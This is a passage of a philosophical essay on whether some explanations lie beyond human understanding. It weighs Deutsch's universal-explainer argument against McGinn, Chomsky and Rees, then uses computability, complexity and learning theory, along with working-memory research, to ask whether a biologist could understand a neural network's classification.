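They think the demand will be hard to meet because people can combine any aid with any other and keep inventing new ones. But an endless supply of combinations can still have a limit, as Chomsky says in reply to Deutsch. Adding and multiplying even numbers, for example, will never produce an odd one. Every aid to thought must also end in something that a person can take in. Perhaps this requirement excludes nothing important, but the variety of aids does not show that.

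Whether an optimist needs a proof of his own depends on how much he claims. Boudry and colleagues accept that inquiry might one day stop, and Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have answered McGinn's argument without showing that nothing is closed to the human mind. Their claims are modest, so they have little to prove. Deutsch claims much more. A mysterian says that at least one explanation, available to some possible mind, is beyond human reach with any combination of aids. Deutsch says that no such explanation exists. One of them must be right, but neither view wins by default, so Deutsch needs an argument as general as the one McGinn was asked for.

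### A theory divided among a thousand people

Other people are probably the most important aid. Boudry and colleagues say that no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but that the scientific community does. Dennett calls this "distributed comprehension". He thinks people insist that one person must have all the understanding because they admire the lone genius who has everything worked out.

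Suppose that the theory of the learner's tissue groups is so long that a thousand specialists each know a part of it. Whether anyone understands the whole depends on how the theory is divided among them. Many physicists can explain what the Higgs boson is, why theory predicted it and how the debris of a collision reveals it. They take the detector's electronics on trust, but they understand the discovery in outline and could study any part more closely.

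A thousand mathematicians could check the Riemann proof by taking 17,000 lines each and confirming that every step was valid. They could do this without any of them learning why the hypothesis is true, because an idea may span far more of the proof than any one person has read. They would be like Turing's clerk, who follows the rules without knowing what they are for.

So a group needs people who understand the connections as well as people who understand the parts, though no one person has to know all the connections. If each specialist understood how her part joined the next, the group could answer any question about the theory by passing it along, and it would be fair to say that the group understood something that none of its members did. But such understanding is easy to lose. Boudry and colleagues count scientists of past generations among a living scientist's aids, but if the only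 person who understood one connection dies, even leaving good notes, the group no longer understands that connection until somebody learns it from the notes.

A group like this would count against closure as McGinn defined it, because his definition applies to types of mind and all thousand specialists have the same type. If each can understand her own part and how it joins the next, none of the parts or connections requires a concept that humans cannot form. The biologist may still be unable to hold the whole theory in mind at once, but the obstacle would be its length. Deutsch can say that with enough time and memory she could learn all thousand parts herself and see how they fit. He would then have to explain why a mind like hers could never need anything besides more time and memory.

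## Universal explainers: Deutsch's argument

Deutsch thinks a mind like the biologist's needs only time and memory because it can already create explanations, which is the ability that matters most. He made the case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book about why knowledge has grown so quickly since the scientific revolution. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that people "can never understand things fully". He denies only that there is a barrier at which their understanding has to stop improving, and he doesn't promise that it will improve. His claim could still be true if civilisation collapsed before anyone understood the learner's tissue groups.

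### Good explanations and reach

According to *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, a good explanation in Deutsch's sense accounts for observations and is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The ancient Greeks said that winter comes because the goddess Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld, and her mother Demeter, who makes the crops grow, grieves until she returns. The story would account for winter just as well if anger replaced the grief, or a stolen ring replaced Persephone. The modern explanation is that the earth spins on a tilted axis, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. This explanation is hard to vary because changing the angle of the tilt would give the wrong length for a midsummer day in Athens.

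The Earth's tilt also explains things the Greeks never asked about, such as why Australia has its summer in January. An explanation's reach is the range of problems it solves beyond those its authors had in mind. Deutsch thinks explanations can solve problems that evolution cannot, because natural selection works through small changes, each of which must leave the organism able to survive. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that we therefore shouldn't expect any species to evolve a defence against asteroids, because they strike too rarely for selection to favour its early stages. An engineer, by contrast, can describe a completely new design in a sentence and find its flaws before building anything.

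### The jump to universality

The simplest way to write a number is to make one mark for each thing counted. Roman numerals save effort with symbols for 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, but writing a million with them takes either a thousand Ms or a new symbol. The decimal system has ten digits and a rule that moving a digit one place to the left makes it worth ten times as much, which are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch uses the term "jump to universality" for a modest improvement like this, which enables a system that could do some things of a certain kind to do all of them.

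Computers made a similar jump. In a dialogue that Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that washing machines used to have circuits that could only run washing machines. Manufacturers now find it cheaper to install a universal chip and program it. Pinker objected that nobody should try to play video games on a washing machine's chip. Deutsch agreed that the parts connecting a computer to the outside world don't become universal when the computation does.

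Deutsch thinks our ancestors made this kind of jump in explanation because they needed to copy each other. Apes copy complicated behaviour slowly and badly. The psychologist Richard Byrne watched gorillas with a disabled thumb use a routine to get at food. By Deutsch's account, they kept making a movement that their injury had made useless, as if they didn't know what it was for. To copy something more complicated, a learner has to guess what the other individual is trying to achieve, which is already a kind of explanation. Deutsch suggests that early humans used this ability almost entirely for copying, so their technology improved very slowly for hundreds of thousands of years.

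He calls this his best guess. If it is right, it answers Pinker's question of why evolution would have produced minds that can understand more than they needed to, since the ability's usefulness for copying would have been enough for it to evolve. But it doesn't show that the ability was universal. Guessing why a neighbour strikes a stone at a certain angle is very different from guessing that space is curved, and an ability that evolved for the first kind of guess need not extend to every guess of the second kind.

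### Rees and the chimpanzee

Martin Rees had speculated that, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, there could be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes a remark attributed to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If we lack something that no such aid could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that part of the world is inexplicable. He calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", and says that people who accept it might as well have kept the Greek myth that explains the seasons through Persephone.

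Deutsch also rejects the comparison with chimpanzees. The comparison works only if a chimpanzee understands some things and not others, as Rees thinks we do, and Deutsch doubts that any nonhuman animal understands anything. He told Cowen that "everything is incomprehensible to a cat". In *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered the counterexample of a cat that works out, without seeing anyone do it, that it can open a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle. Patel suggested that if a cat can have a limited form of creativity, perhaps people's creativity is limited too. Deutsch replied that genes can contain programs sophisticated enough to deal with new surroundings, as when a wolf chases a rabbit through trees it has never seen.

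The reply is plausible for wolves, but it is rather easy to vary, because almost anything clever an animal does could come from some unknown program in its genes. Deutsch says he would count telling a story or forming an explanation as creative, but an animal might have a limited understanding of doors without being able to tell anyone about it.

### Adding hardware

Deutsch's answer about speed and memory is convincing, but it does little to weaken McGinn's position, since McGinn never said that we fail to understand consciousness because we think too slowly. The harder objection is that extraterrestrials might have special brain machinery for concepts that we lack the machinery to grasp. Deutsch told Patel that any such machinery would have to be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could do the job equally well by computing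 which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. He gives the example of someone born without the part of the brain that love requires, who could feel love with the device in place. He thinks the same is true of whatever part of the brain provides mathematical insight.

This argument relies on Deutsch's claim that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which is still an open question. Even if the claim is true, it is not obvious that a person with such a device would show what people can understand. Suppose surgeons connect the biologist's brain to a device containing a complete copy of the learner, and she can then explain the tissue groups to anyone with a similar device. In a sense, a human being now understands them, but extraterrestrial surgeons could do the same for a chimpanzee. Deutsch comes close to accepting this, because he told Patel that someone could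 in principle program an ape with a fully human intellect, though it would take intricate changes to the ape's neurons. If additions of this kind count, chimpanzees are not closed to quantum theory either, and Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers no longer distinguishes people from chimpanzees.

Deutsch can distinguish the two cases. The ape would need a new program, whereas he thinks people already have the right one and only need more hardware to run it. This distinction holds if the device only gives the biologist extra memory. But if it supplies a missing way of forming concepts, it changes her mind as the surgeons would change the ape's. McGinn defined closure for types of mind, so he could reply that the device had given her a different type of mind.

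She could find out by trying to teach the concept to a colleague who had only ordinary aids, such as paper and a computer. If she succeeded, the device was just a convenience. If she never could, however long they both tried, the mysterian would be right about people in the sense he intended. Deutsch would expect her to succeed, because he thinks minds that can explain things don't need special machinery to do it.

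### Zeus behind the barrier

McGinn and Chomsky don't believe in the supernatural. McGinn thinks that whatever links the brain to consciousness is as natural as digestion, and Chomsky thinks that a different intelligence might find our mysteries simple. Both allow that a truth may have an explanation that people can never reach. Deutsch moves from "people cannot explain this" to "this is inexplicable", and that step is valid only if people can explain everything that has an explanation. Since this is what he set out to prove, the dilemma as he states it assumes its conclusion. The step also fails for other creatures. Chimpanzees will never understand quantum theory, which applies to every atom in their bodies, but that doesn't make anything about those atoms supernatural.

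Deutsch knew his opponents could say that somebody else might have the explanation, since his passage about Persephone refers to a realm "explicable only to superhumans". He thinks this makes no difference. He told Cowen that whatever lay beyond such a barrier would be "just the same as it would be if Zeus reigned" there, and that someone who accepts Zeus has no way to answer someone else who says it was Odin. He rejects the idea that we live in a computer simulation for the same reason. Cowen complained that this dismisses an empirical claim on methodological grounds. Deutsch answered that a simulation nobody can get out of is not an empirical claim, because neither observation nor argument could distinguish it from Zeus.

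Deutsch is right that "nobody can understand this" explains nothing. But the Greeks used Zeus to explain thunder, whereas Rees was only saying that our abilities may have limits. A claim can be true without explaining anything. For example, there are very likely beetle species that nobody will ever find, although this claim explains nothing about the beetles and nobody could confirm it by finding one.

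When Patel raised the idea that some problems are insoluble, Deutsch reasonably replied that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why, as logicians do when they prove that a mathematical statement is undecidable. He also admitted that his own view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. McGinn tried to provide such an explanation with his CALM conjecture, according to which human reason can deal only with things made of simple parts that combine by laws. The conjecture has serious problems, but they are common among speculative theories about the mind.

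Deutsch's strongest reply is his remark to Cowen that whatever lies beyond the barrier is going to affect us. Suppose the biologist can never understand some truth about the tissue samples. If it made no difference to anything she could observe, it could hardly help predict which patients fall ill. If it does make a difference, she can notice it, guess at the cause, test her guess and look for a better one. The mysterian then has to explain why she would ever have to stop doing this.

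But she might never have to stop learning and still never reach the true explanation, just as the sum 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... rises with every term but never reaches 1/2. Astronomers who kept adding circles to Ptolemy's system could have predicted the planets' positions more and more accurately without ever guessing that the earth moves. Somebody did guess it, and Deutsch would say that somebody always can. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that hidden causes have visible effects.

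In a later chapter of the book, Deutsch says there could conceivably be other levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer. He assumes only "tentatively" that there are none, because the relevant human abilities seem to have arrived in a single jump. If intermediate levels are conceivable, then a mind could explain a great deal without being able to explain everything. Whether people have such a mind depends on how their minds work, and no argument about the supernatural can settle that.

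### English, Greek and the real numbers

Chomsky replied to Deutsch in 2014. He quoted the philosopher and physicist David Albert, who had summarised Deutsch's book as saying that a community that has learned to seek good explanations has capacities that are, in the long run, "literally, mathematically, infinite". Chomsky accepted that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but said that this didn't make it limitless. English is infinite, because its speakers can always make new sentences, but it doesn't include Greek. The integers are infinite too, but they leave out many real numbers, such as the square root of 2.

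A Deutschian can answer that English speakers lose very little by not knowing Greek. They can borrow a Greek word, or explain in a paragraph what a Greek says in a phrase. The two languages have different sentences, but people can explain much the same things in either.

The real numbers are a better example for Chomsky, because some of them cannot be described. One can list all finite texts in an alphabet by starting with the one-letter texts, then the two-letter texts, and so on. But the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every real number. Given any list, one can write a decimal, using only 4s and 5s, whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. This decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore more real numbers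 than texts, and most real numbers have no description of their own in any given language.

However, the same limit applies to extraterrestrials and machines if they also have to express their explanations in finite texts, so it gives no reason to think they would have explanations we couldn't reach. People also understand the real numbers well as a system, although they cannot name each one.

A Deutschian can also reply that Chomsky's objection, "infinite is not limitless", answers a different argument, because Deutsch's relies on universality. The decimal system is better than Roman numerals because a fixed set of digits can represent every whole number, and the objection doesn't apply to it because no whole number is missing. But every universal system is universal only over a particular range. The decimal system, for example, can't express the square root of 2 exactly in a finite string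 of digits. Chomsky can therefore agree that people made a jump to universality and ask what range it gave them. If the range includes only the explanations that human minds can form, Deutsch's claim is trivially true, so he needs it to include every possible explanation. Mathematicians can specify a range of numbers or computations exactly and prove that a system covers it, but nobody has a comparable account of all possible explanations.

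### Differences between people

If everyone is a universal explainer, it is puzzling that people differ so much in what they learn. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing.

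Deutsch replied that a problem affecting so many people must be one of software, meaning the programs and ideas in their minds, because brain defects are not that common. He compared these people to Brett Hall, a supporter of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn. A person who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn much of a new culture before she could learn physics, but he thinks her brain would not prevent it.

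Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days, which suggests that the differences between people come largely from their genes. Deutsch suggested that parents may unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share, and that this treatment could affect their scores. Patel answered that the trait would have to be one that parents respond to reliably but researchers have never identified. Deutsch's suggestion is possible, but it isn't a good explanation by his own standard, because supposing an unknown cause could explain away almost any correlation.

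Deutsch didn't need to dispute the twin studies. As Pinker explained in the dialogue, heritability measures how much of the variation within a group of people comes from genetic differences, not how any one person's mind works. One computer may be a thousand times faster than another because of its design, though both are universal. Similarly, IQ could be largely inherited and slower learners could still understand quantum theory in the end. But when Walker asked whether heritable behaviour would limit people as universal explainers, Deutsch conceded too much by answering, "It would if it was true."

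If Deutsch accepted that people inherit different abilities, he could still call them all universal explainers, but the label would tell us little about how well they think in practice. According to the podcast *Episode 53*, Hall concludes from universality that everyone is equally intelligent, meaning that they have an equal capacity to learn. morningstar-daemon's *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) calls such reasoning a category mistake, like treating all universal computers as equally capable despite their different speeds and amounts of memory. That is a fair criticism of Hall's conclusion, though it leaves open whether people differ in what they could understand given unlimited time.

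Deutsch accepts that some people have such severe brain damage that no amount of teaching would enable them to read a driving licence. Since a human brain can fall short of universality, a mysterian might ask how we know that an ordinary brain isn't also missing something. Deutsch would say that universality is a threshold, and that a mind that has crossed it is missing nothing further. The literacy survey cannot settle the question because it records what people had learned, not what they could have learned after decades of patient teaching.

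### Artificial people

Deutsch expects that people will one day build an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means a machine that can do every kind of thinking that people can. He told Walker that this must be possible because a universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, including a brain. He also thinks no machine could be more than an AGI, because no program can compute more than a universal Turing machine can. In Sana's 2025 podcast *David Deutsch*, he says that an AGI might think very fast, but only because it had a fast computer, and people can use fast computers too. He concludes that an AGI would be a person with the same range of thought as us and should have the same rights. He regards forcing one to work for us as slavery.

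This argument leaves a gap between computing and explaining, because a universal computer can run programs that differ greatly in what they can do, such as a chess program and a language program. Deutsch himself told Sana that brains, chess engines and language models are equivalent as hardware and differ only in their programs. So his claim about people must be that the human program is as general as any program could be. But he also says that nobody understands that kind of program, even in principle, and he told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. By that standard, nobody can yet prove that people are universal explainers.

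Deutsch doesn't think current AI systems are AGIs. He told Sana that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had perhaps doubled his writing speed, and that he hoped they would go further. But he thinks they are developing in almost the opposite direction from AGI. A few months later, he told Colwell (*David Deutsch*, 2025) in an interview that the field was nowhere near AGI and that existing language models were not the way to get there. He expects the first sign of progress to be a book or paper that explains what general intelligence is, rather than something a machine does.

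His exchange with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggests that a machine could convince him after all. According to telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Altman was speaking at an event in Berlin on 24 September 2025 when the host surprised him by connecting Deutsch from Oxford. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could say why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Solving quantum gravity means reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. His reason, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, was that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations". He thinks we know that people are general intelligences because we can tell the story of how they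 came to their ideas.

Physicists could check a model's solution to quantum gravity, but it would be much harder to check its account of how it made the discovery. A model that had learned from thousands of scientists' accounts of their discoveries could probably write a convincing one about itself, whether or not it was true. To pass the test, a model that solved quantum gravity would also have to say why it had chosen the problem.

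If the biologist's learner were an AGI, Deutsch would expect her to be able to understand any explanation it had. Otherwise, he would say it had no explanation of the tissue groups, however well it sorted them. He told Cowen that genes contain knowledge of how to carry out photosynthesis, which transformed the planet long before anyone could explain it. The learner might likewise have knowledge without an explanation, and the biologist would then have to create the explanation herself.

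## What computational universality gives a finite mind

To explain the tissue groups herself, the biologist would have to form whatever concepts the explanation needs. Fodor's best-known argument, from 1975, is that nobody can learn a language that expresses more than a language they already know. This implies that learning could never extend the range of concepts she can express.

Fodor thought that learning a concept could only mean forming and testing hypotheses about it. Suppose an experimenter uses the made-up word "dax" for anything that is small or red, and shows a volunteer examples until she applies it correctly. At some point she must consider the hypothesis that daxes are things that are small or red. But anyone who can consider this hypothesis can already think of something as small or red, so the examples only taught her which concept the word expresses. If a concept has no simpler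 parts, she cannot even state the right hypothesis until she has the concept. In 1981 Fodor added that nearly all single words express concepts without simpler parts, which implied that even the concept of a carburettor is innate. He allowed that a blow on the head might give someone a new concept, but did not count that as learning.

Many psychologists find this conclusion absurd but have had trouble agreeing on what is wrong with the argument. If the argument is sound, a mysterian can say that no teacher could give the biologist a concept she was not born able to express.

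### Nothing left to express

In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) agree with Fodor that learning cannot increase what people can express in theory, but only because they think people can already express everything. By the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine can carry out any computation, so no extra part would let it compute anything new. If the human mind is a universal computer, every concept is a computation it could carry out, so no concept is out of reach in theory.

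Rule and Piantadosi's main evidence is that people master systems known to be universal. One of these, Rule 110, works on a row of black and white squares. Eight rules determine each square's next colour from its current colour and its neighbours' colours. For example, a black square between two black squares turns white. With the right starting row, this system can carry out any computation. People also learn programming languages, which are universal too, and can reason about what programs will do. Rule and Piantadosi say that people could do this only if their own minds were universal.

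Someone who applies Rule 110 on paper only has to look at three squares at a time and remember eight rules, because the paper stores the rest. Turing's machine likewise has a finite list of rules and is universal only with its tape. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a mind with external memory is universal better than the claim that an unaided brain is. That is enough for the biologist, who can use paper. But Rule and Piantadosi also say that people can analyse virtually any computation, and the proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules out a general method for doing so.

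If the learner is an ordinary program, its concept is a computation. A mysterian who denies that the human mind is a computer would still need a reason to think that the biologist's mind cannot carry out that computation.

Rule and Piantadosi also answer Fodor's claim that most concepts have no parts. A text file consists of bits, though not usually of smaller text files. Similarly, a concept that nobody can define in terms of other concepts may still consist of simpler computations that have no names. They suggest this is why the verb "to paint" is so hard to define. If the learner's concept is like this, the biologist may have to pick it up from examples, as children pick up "paint", because no definition in words would capture it.

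In practice, learning can extend what a limited mind can express. If a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, it can't directly build a concept that takes six. But it can combine three of the symbols and name the result, do the same with the other three, and then combine the two names. Fodor knew about such limits but thought they had no theoretical interest, and he framed his argument around minds with unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi reply that real people are in the opposite situation, with a complete set of basic operations but very limited resources for using them.

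### Having part of a concept

Fodor assumed that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. Rule and Piantadosi propose a measure with degrees instead. Let T(c) be the number of bits it takes to specify a concept c, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Let R(c) be the number of bits that a particular mind must still get from outside before it can form the concept. Then

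degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which has about 489,000 characters. Because English is fairly predictable, each character carries only about 1.2 bits, so T is about 587,000 bits. A word processor with only a keyboard has essentially none of the text, since the typist has to supply it all. A second also has a button for each of the 19 chapters, and the typist only has to press them in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so this takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. A third has a keyboard and a button for each of the 4,850 or so sentences. Putting those in order takes about 52,400 bits (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but that figure uses the natural logarithm), so this machine already has about 91 per cent of the text. Because all three have a keyboard, they can produce exactly the same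 texts.

Universality means that the biologist could form the learner's concept, but it doesn't determine whether she needs 57 more bits of information or 587,000. R can be larger than T if a mind's habits of thought lead it away from the concept. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that this may be true of relativity, because people tend to think of space and time as Newton did. R can also be infinite. Young indigo buntings learn to navigate by watching the night sky, but the mechanism they use for this could not form the concept of a carburettor, however much information it received. In these terms, McGinn's claim of closure is that R is infinite for some human concept-forming task, while Rule and Piantadosi hold that R is never infinite for people.

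There is a mathematical reason to think R would be finite for a universal mind. Anyone can turn a description in one universal language into a description in another by adding a program that translates between them. This program adds the same length to the description of every concept. If the learner can specify its concept briefly, the biologist needs at most that description and the translator. But nobody knows how long the translator would be, and the biologist could have a complete description of a computation without understanding it.

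### A trillion multiplications

Executing a computation means carrying out its steps, which the clerk in Turing's model of computation could do without understanding them, and expressing a computation means having a description that identifies it. Universality guarantees that a person with enough time and paper can do both with any program, but it does not guarantee that the person will understand the program.

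Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses an example to show that being able to describe a number may not be enough to know it. When he wrote, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, yet nobody would have called that number known. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but no method known to be fast for the second.

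Executing a computation may achieve just as little. Suppose the learner is a neural network that outputs its verdicts in words and has a trillion parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts. If the network uses all its parameters, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. At one multiplication a second without stopping, the biologist would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. She would then have one token, perhaps the word "high" from "high risk", and would know no more than she does now about why the network produced it.

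A billion people sharing the work could do the multiplications in about 17 minutes, but they would be no wiser than she was.

The American philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are so good that people outside think he knows the language. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything just by running a program. Some critics reply that the man and the rule book together might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. The biologist's case doesn't depend on who is right, because Searle and these critics agree that the man doesn't understand, and she is in his position when she multiplies by hand.

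Aaronson describes another reply to Searle that is more useful to the biologist. Searle's story makes it easy to imagine the rule book as a giant table with an answer for every possible conversation. Such a table would be finite but far too big for the observable universe. A program that fits in a real computer must be much smaller, and Searle's critics argue that it could still hold those conversations only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and ways of reasoning with them. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to say that a program would be conscious because it was compact. The biologist can draw the more modest conclusion that if the learner correctly sorts far more samples than it could list, it must be using some pattern in them. She could try to understand that pattern without following all trillion steps.

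### How quantity becomes a ceiling

Deutsch's claims about people concern what is possible in principle, as the theory of computability does. Aaronson thinks philosophers should pay at least as much attention to complexity theory, which studies how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. If the time needed grows like n², doubling the size quadruples the time. If it grows like 2ⁿ, adding a single unit to the size doubles the time. Aaronson says the resulting gaps are "so vast that one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well".

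The logician Kurt Gödel noticed the importance of this in 1956. Turing and Church had shown that no mechanical method can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel asked instead whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can settle that question by trying every string of up to n symbols, but even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and the stars would burn out long before it had tried them all. The problem is therefore solvable in principle, but this method is impractical for long proofs. Gödel wanted to know whether there was a much faster one, which is essentially the P versus NP problem and remains unsolved.

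Complexity does not always count against the biologist. The problems that complexity theorists call intractable are, as far as anyone knows, at least as hard for people as for computers, and the learner faces them too. Finding an answer can also be much harder than checking one. Most people would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, but if someone suggests 43 and 37, they can check by multiplying (40 + 3) by (40 − 3) to get 1,600 − 9, which is 1,591. If the learner has already done the searching, the biologist may only need to follow what it found.

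However, she still has to take it in, and she has a limited time to do so. Suppose she reads 50 bits a second without pause for 80 years. At that rate she would finish *The Hobbit* in about three and a quarter hours, so this is generous. Eighty years is about 2.52 × 10⁹ seconds, so in her whole life she would take in

50 × 2.52 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.26 × 10¹¹ bits,

or about 16 gigabytes. If each of the network's trillion parameters takes 16 bits, a list of them fills 2,000 gigabytes, and it would take her about 127 lifetimes to read.

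A large enough amount of information, then, is more than any actual person can take in. If the shortest possible description of a concept fills 100 gigabytes, nobody can read it all in a lifetime. This isn't closure in McGinn's sense, because a human mind that lived longer could keep reading, and Deutsch would add that people might extend their lives or their memories. It isn't quite a soft limit for the biologist either, because she would die with most of the description unread, rather than just progress more slowly.

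### Why most rules are too long to read

The size of a machine is a poor guide to the length of the concept it uses. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, but the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. The biologist's concern is the length of the shortest description, which is one way to define Rule and Piantadosi's T.

Most rules have no short description. Suppose a laboratory makes ten yes-or-no measurements of each tissue sample, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results. A rule for sorting samples into two groups assigns each set of results to one group or the other, so a complete table of the assignments takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than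 the table. With 37 measurements, the table takes about 137 billion bits, more than a biologist could read in a lifetime, and the shortest description of nearly every rule is about as long as the table.

If the learner had picked one of these rules at random, she would have no hope of understanding it. But a machine could learn such a rule only by seeing nearly every case. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant worked out in 1984 when learning from a few examples is possible. In Aaronson's version of the result, the learner considers a fixed set of H rules and sees randomly chosen samples with the correct verdicts. A bad rule, one that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of samples, has a chance of less than 1 − ε of fitting any one of them. It therefore has a chance of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m samples in a row. There are at most H bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all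 the samples is less than H(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough for the learner to see

m = (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

samples.

Now suppose there are 300 measurements, with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of results. If the learner considers only rules it can specify in 1,000 bits, then H is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. After about 14,000 samples, it can be 99 per cent sure that any rule that fits them all is right about at least 95 per cent of new ones. If it considered every possible rule, the formula would require more samples than there are possible sets of results. Considering only rules with short descriptions is therefore one way to learn from few examples. A concept that works well on new samples may have a description short enough for the biologist to read.

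It may not, however. "Short" here means short compared with a table of 2 × 10⁹⁰ verdicts, so a 100-gigabyte description would count. There is also no general method for finding the shortest description of something. And a short description can be of little use. The network's training program and training samples together fully describe how to produce the learner's concept, and they may be much shorter than the list of parameters. The biologist could read them all and still not know what the samples in a group have in common.

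Aaronson points out a larger gap between learning in this sense and understanding. Valiant's result applies only if the new samples come from the same source as the old ones. It describes a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist like Einstein who predicts something quite unlike anything anyone has observed. Aaronson cites Deutsch's book because Deutsch thinks science aims at explanations that reach beyond familiar cases. Aaronson says a mathematical theory of that kind of learning is still an open problem. Without one, nobody can calculate how many examples or bits a person needs to understand something.

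### Four variables at once

A person's lifespan limits how much she can learn. There may also be a limit on how much she can consider at once, and some theories might exceed that limit however long she lived. The Australian psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues looked for such a limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Their 30 volunteers were academic staff and graduate students experienced in interpreting statistical graphs.

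Each problem showed invented data about an everyday topic as a bar graph, and the volunteers had to complete a description to match it. In a problem about cakes, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Freshness and flavor then interact, so nobody can describe the pattern by considering each variable separately. Harder problems had interactions between three, four or five variables, each with two values. When the experimenters compared levels of difficulty, they tried to keep the amount of text and the number of bars the same, for example by comparing one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems.

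The volunteers were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one remark about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can handle at most about four related variables.

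Other work gives similar numbers, though they depend on what researchers count. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central store of working memory at three to five meaningful items in young adults, while *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a dispute among psychologists over whether the number is nearer four or seven. The limit also rises as children grow up. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Chomsky would expect biological endowment to produce a limit that appears as the brain matures.

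People routinely get around this limit by working in steps. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, discuss a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is surprisingly hard to hold in mind but easy to solve in stages. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. People also combine several variables into one. A student who has learned that velocity is distance divided by time can treat velocity as a single quantity and use it to define acceleration, then use acceleration to define force, without ever having to relate more than four things at once.

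Both methods have drawbacks. The student who treats velocity as a single quantity has to unpack it again to see how it depends on distance and time. Splitting up some facts also loses information. Suppose John played tennis at the school, and John and Mark both played football at the park. Someone could record this in two lists, one matching players to games and one matching games to places, and recover all three facts exactly. But if Mark then plays football at the school too, anyone combining the updated lists would wrongly conclude that John has also played football there. Avoiding this error requires a single list that keeps person, game and place together.

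But the biologist can keep them together on paper by writing out each fact in full, and she can handle a five-way interaction similarly. A graph of five two-valued variables has 32 bars. Subtracting them in pairs gives 16 differences, such as how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones of each sort. Subtracting those in pairs gives 8 numbers for how much flavour changes the preference, and further rounds give 4, 2 and finally 1, which measures the five-way interaction. Each of the 31 subtractions compares only two numbers. She may never see the whole pattern at a glance, but if she keeps her notes, she loses nothing and can say what each number means.

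Halford went further in the university's report, saying that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. As the tesseract example showed, that is true only if understanding such a world means picturing it.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to think of the steps. Halford and colleagues argue that people who cannot represent how the parts of a task are related cannot plan a way to divide it, and that teachers can help with only a small share of the tasks people face. This could stop the biologist if she worked alone, but in the opening case she has a patient teacher. In their 1998 paper, they call the limit of about four soft because estimates vary from study to study. With a good plan and enough paper, she can also go beyond that limit.

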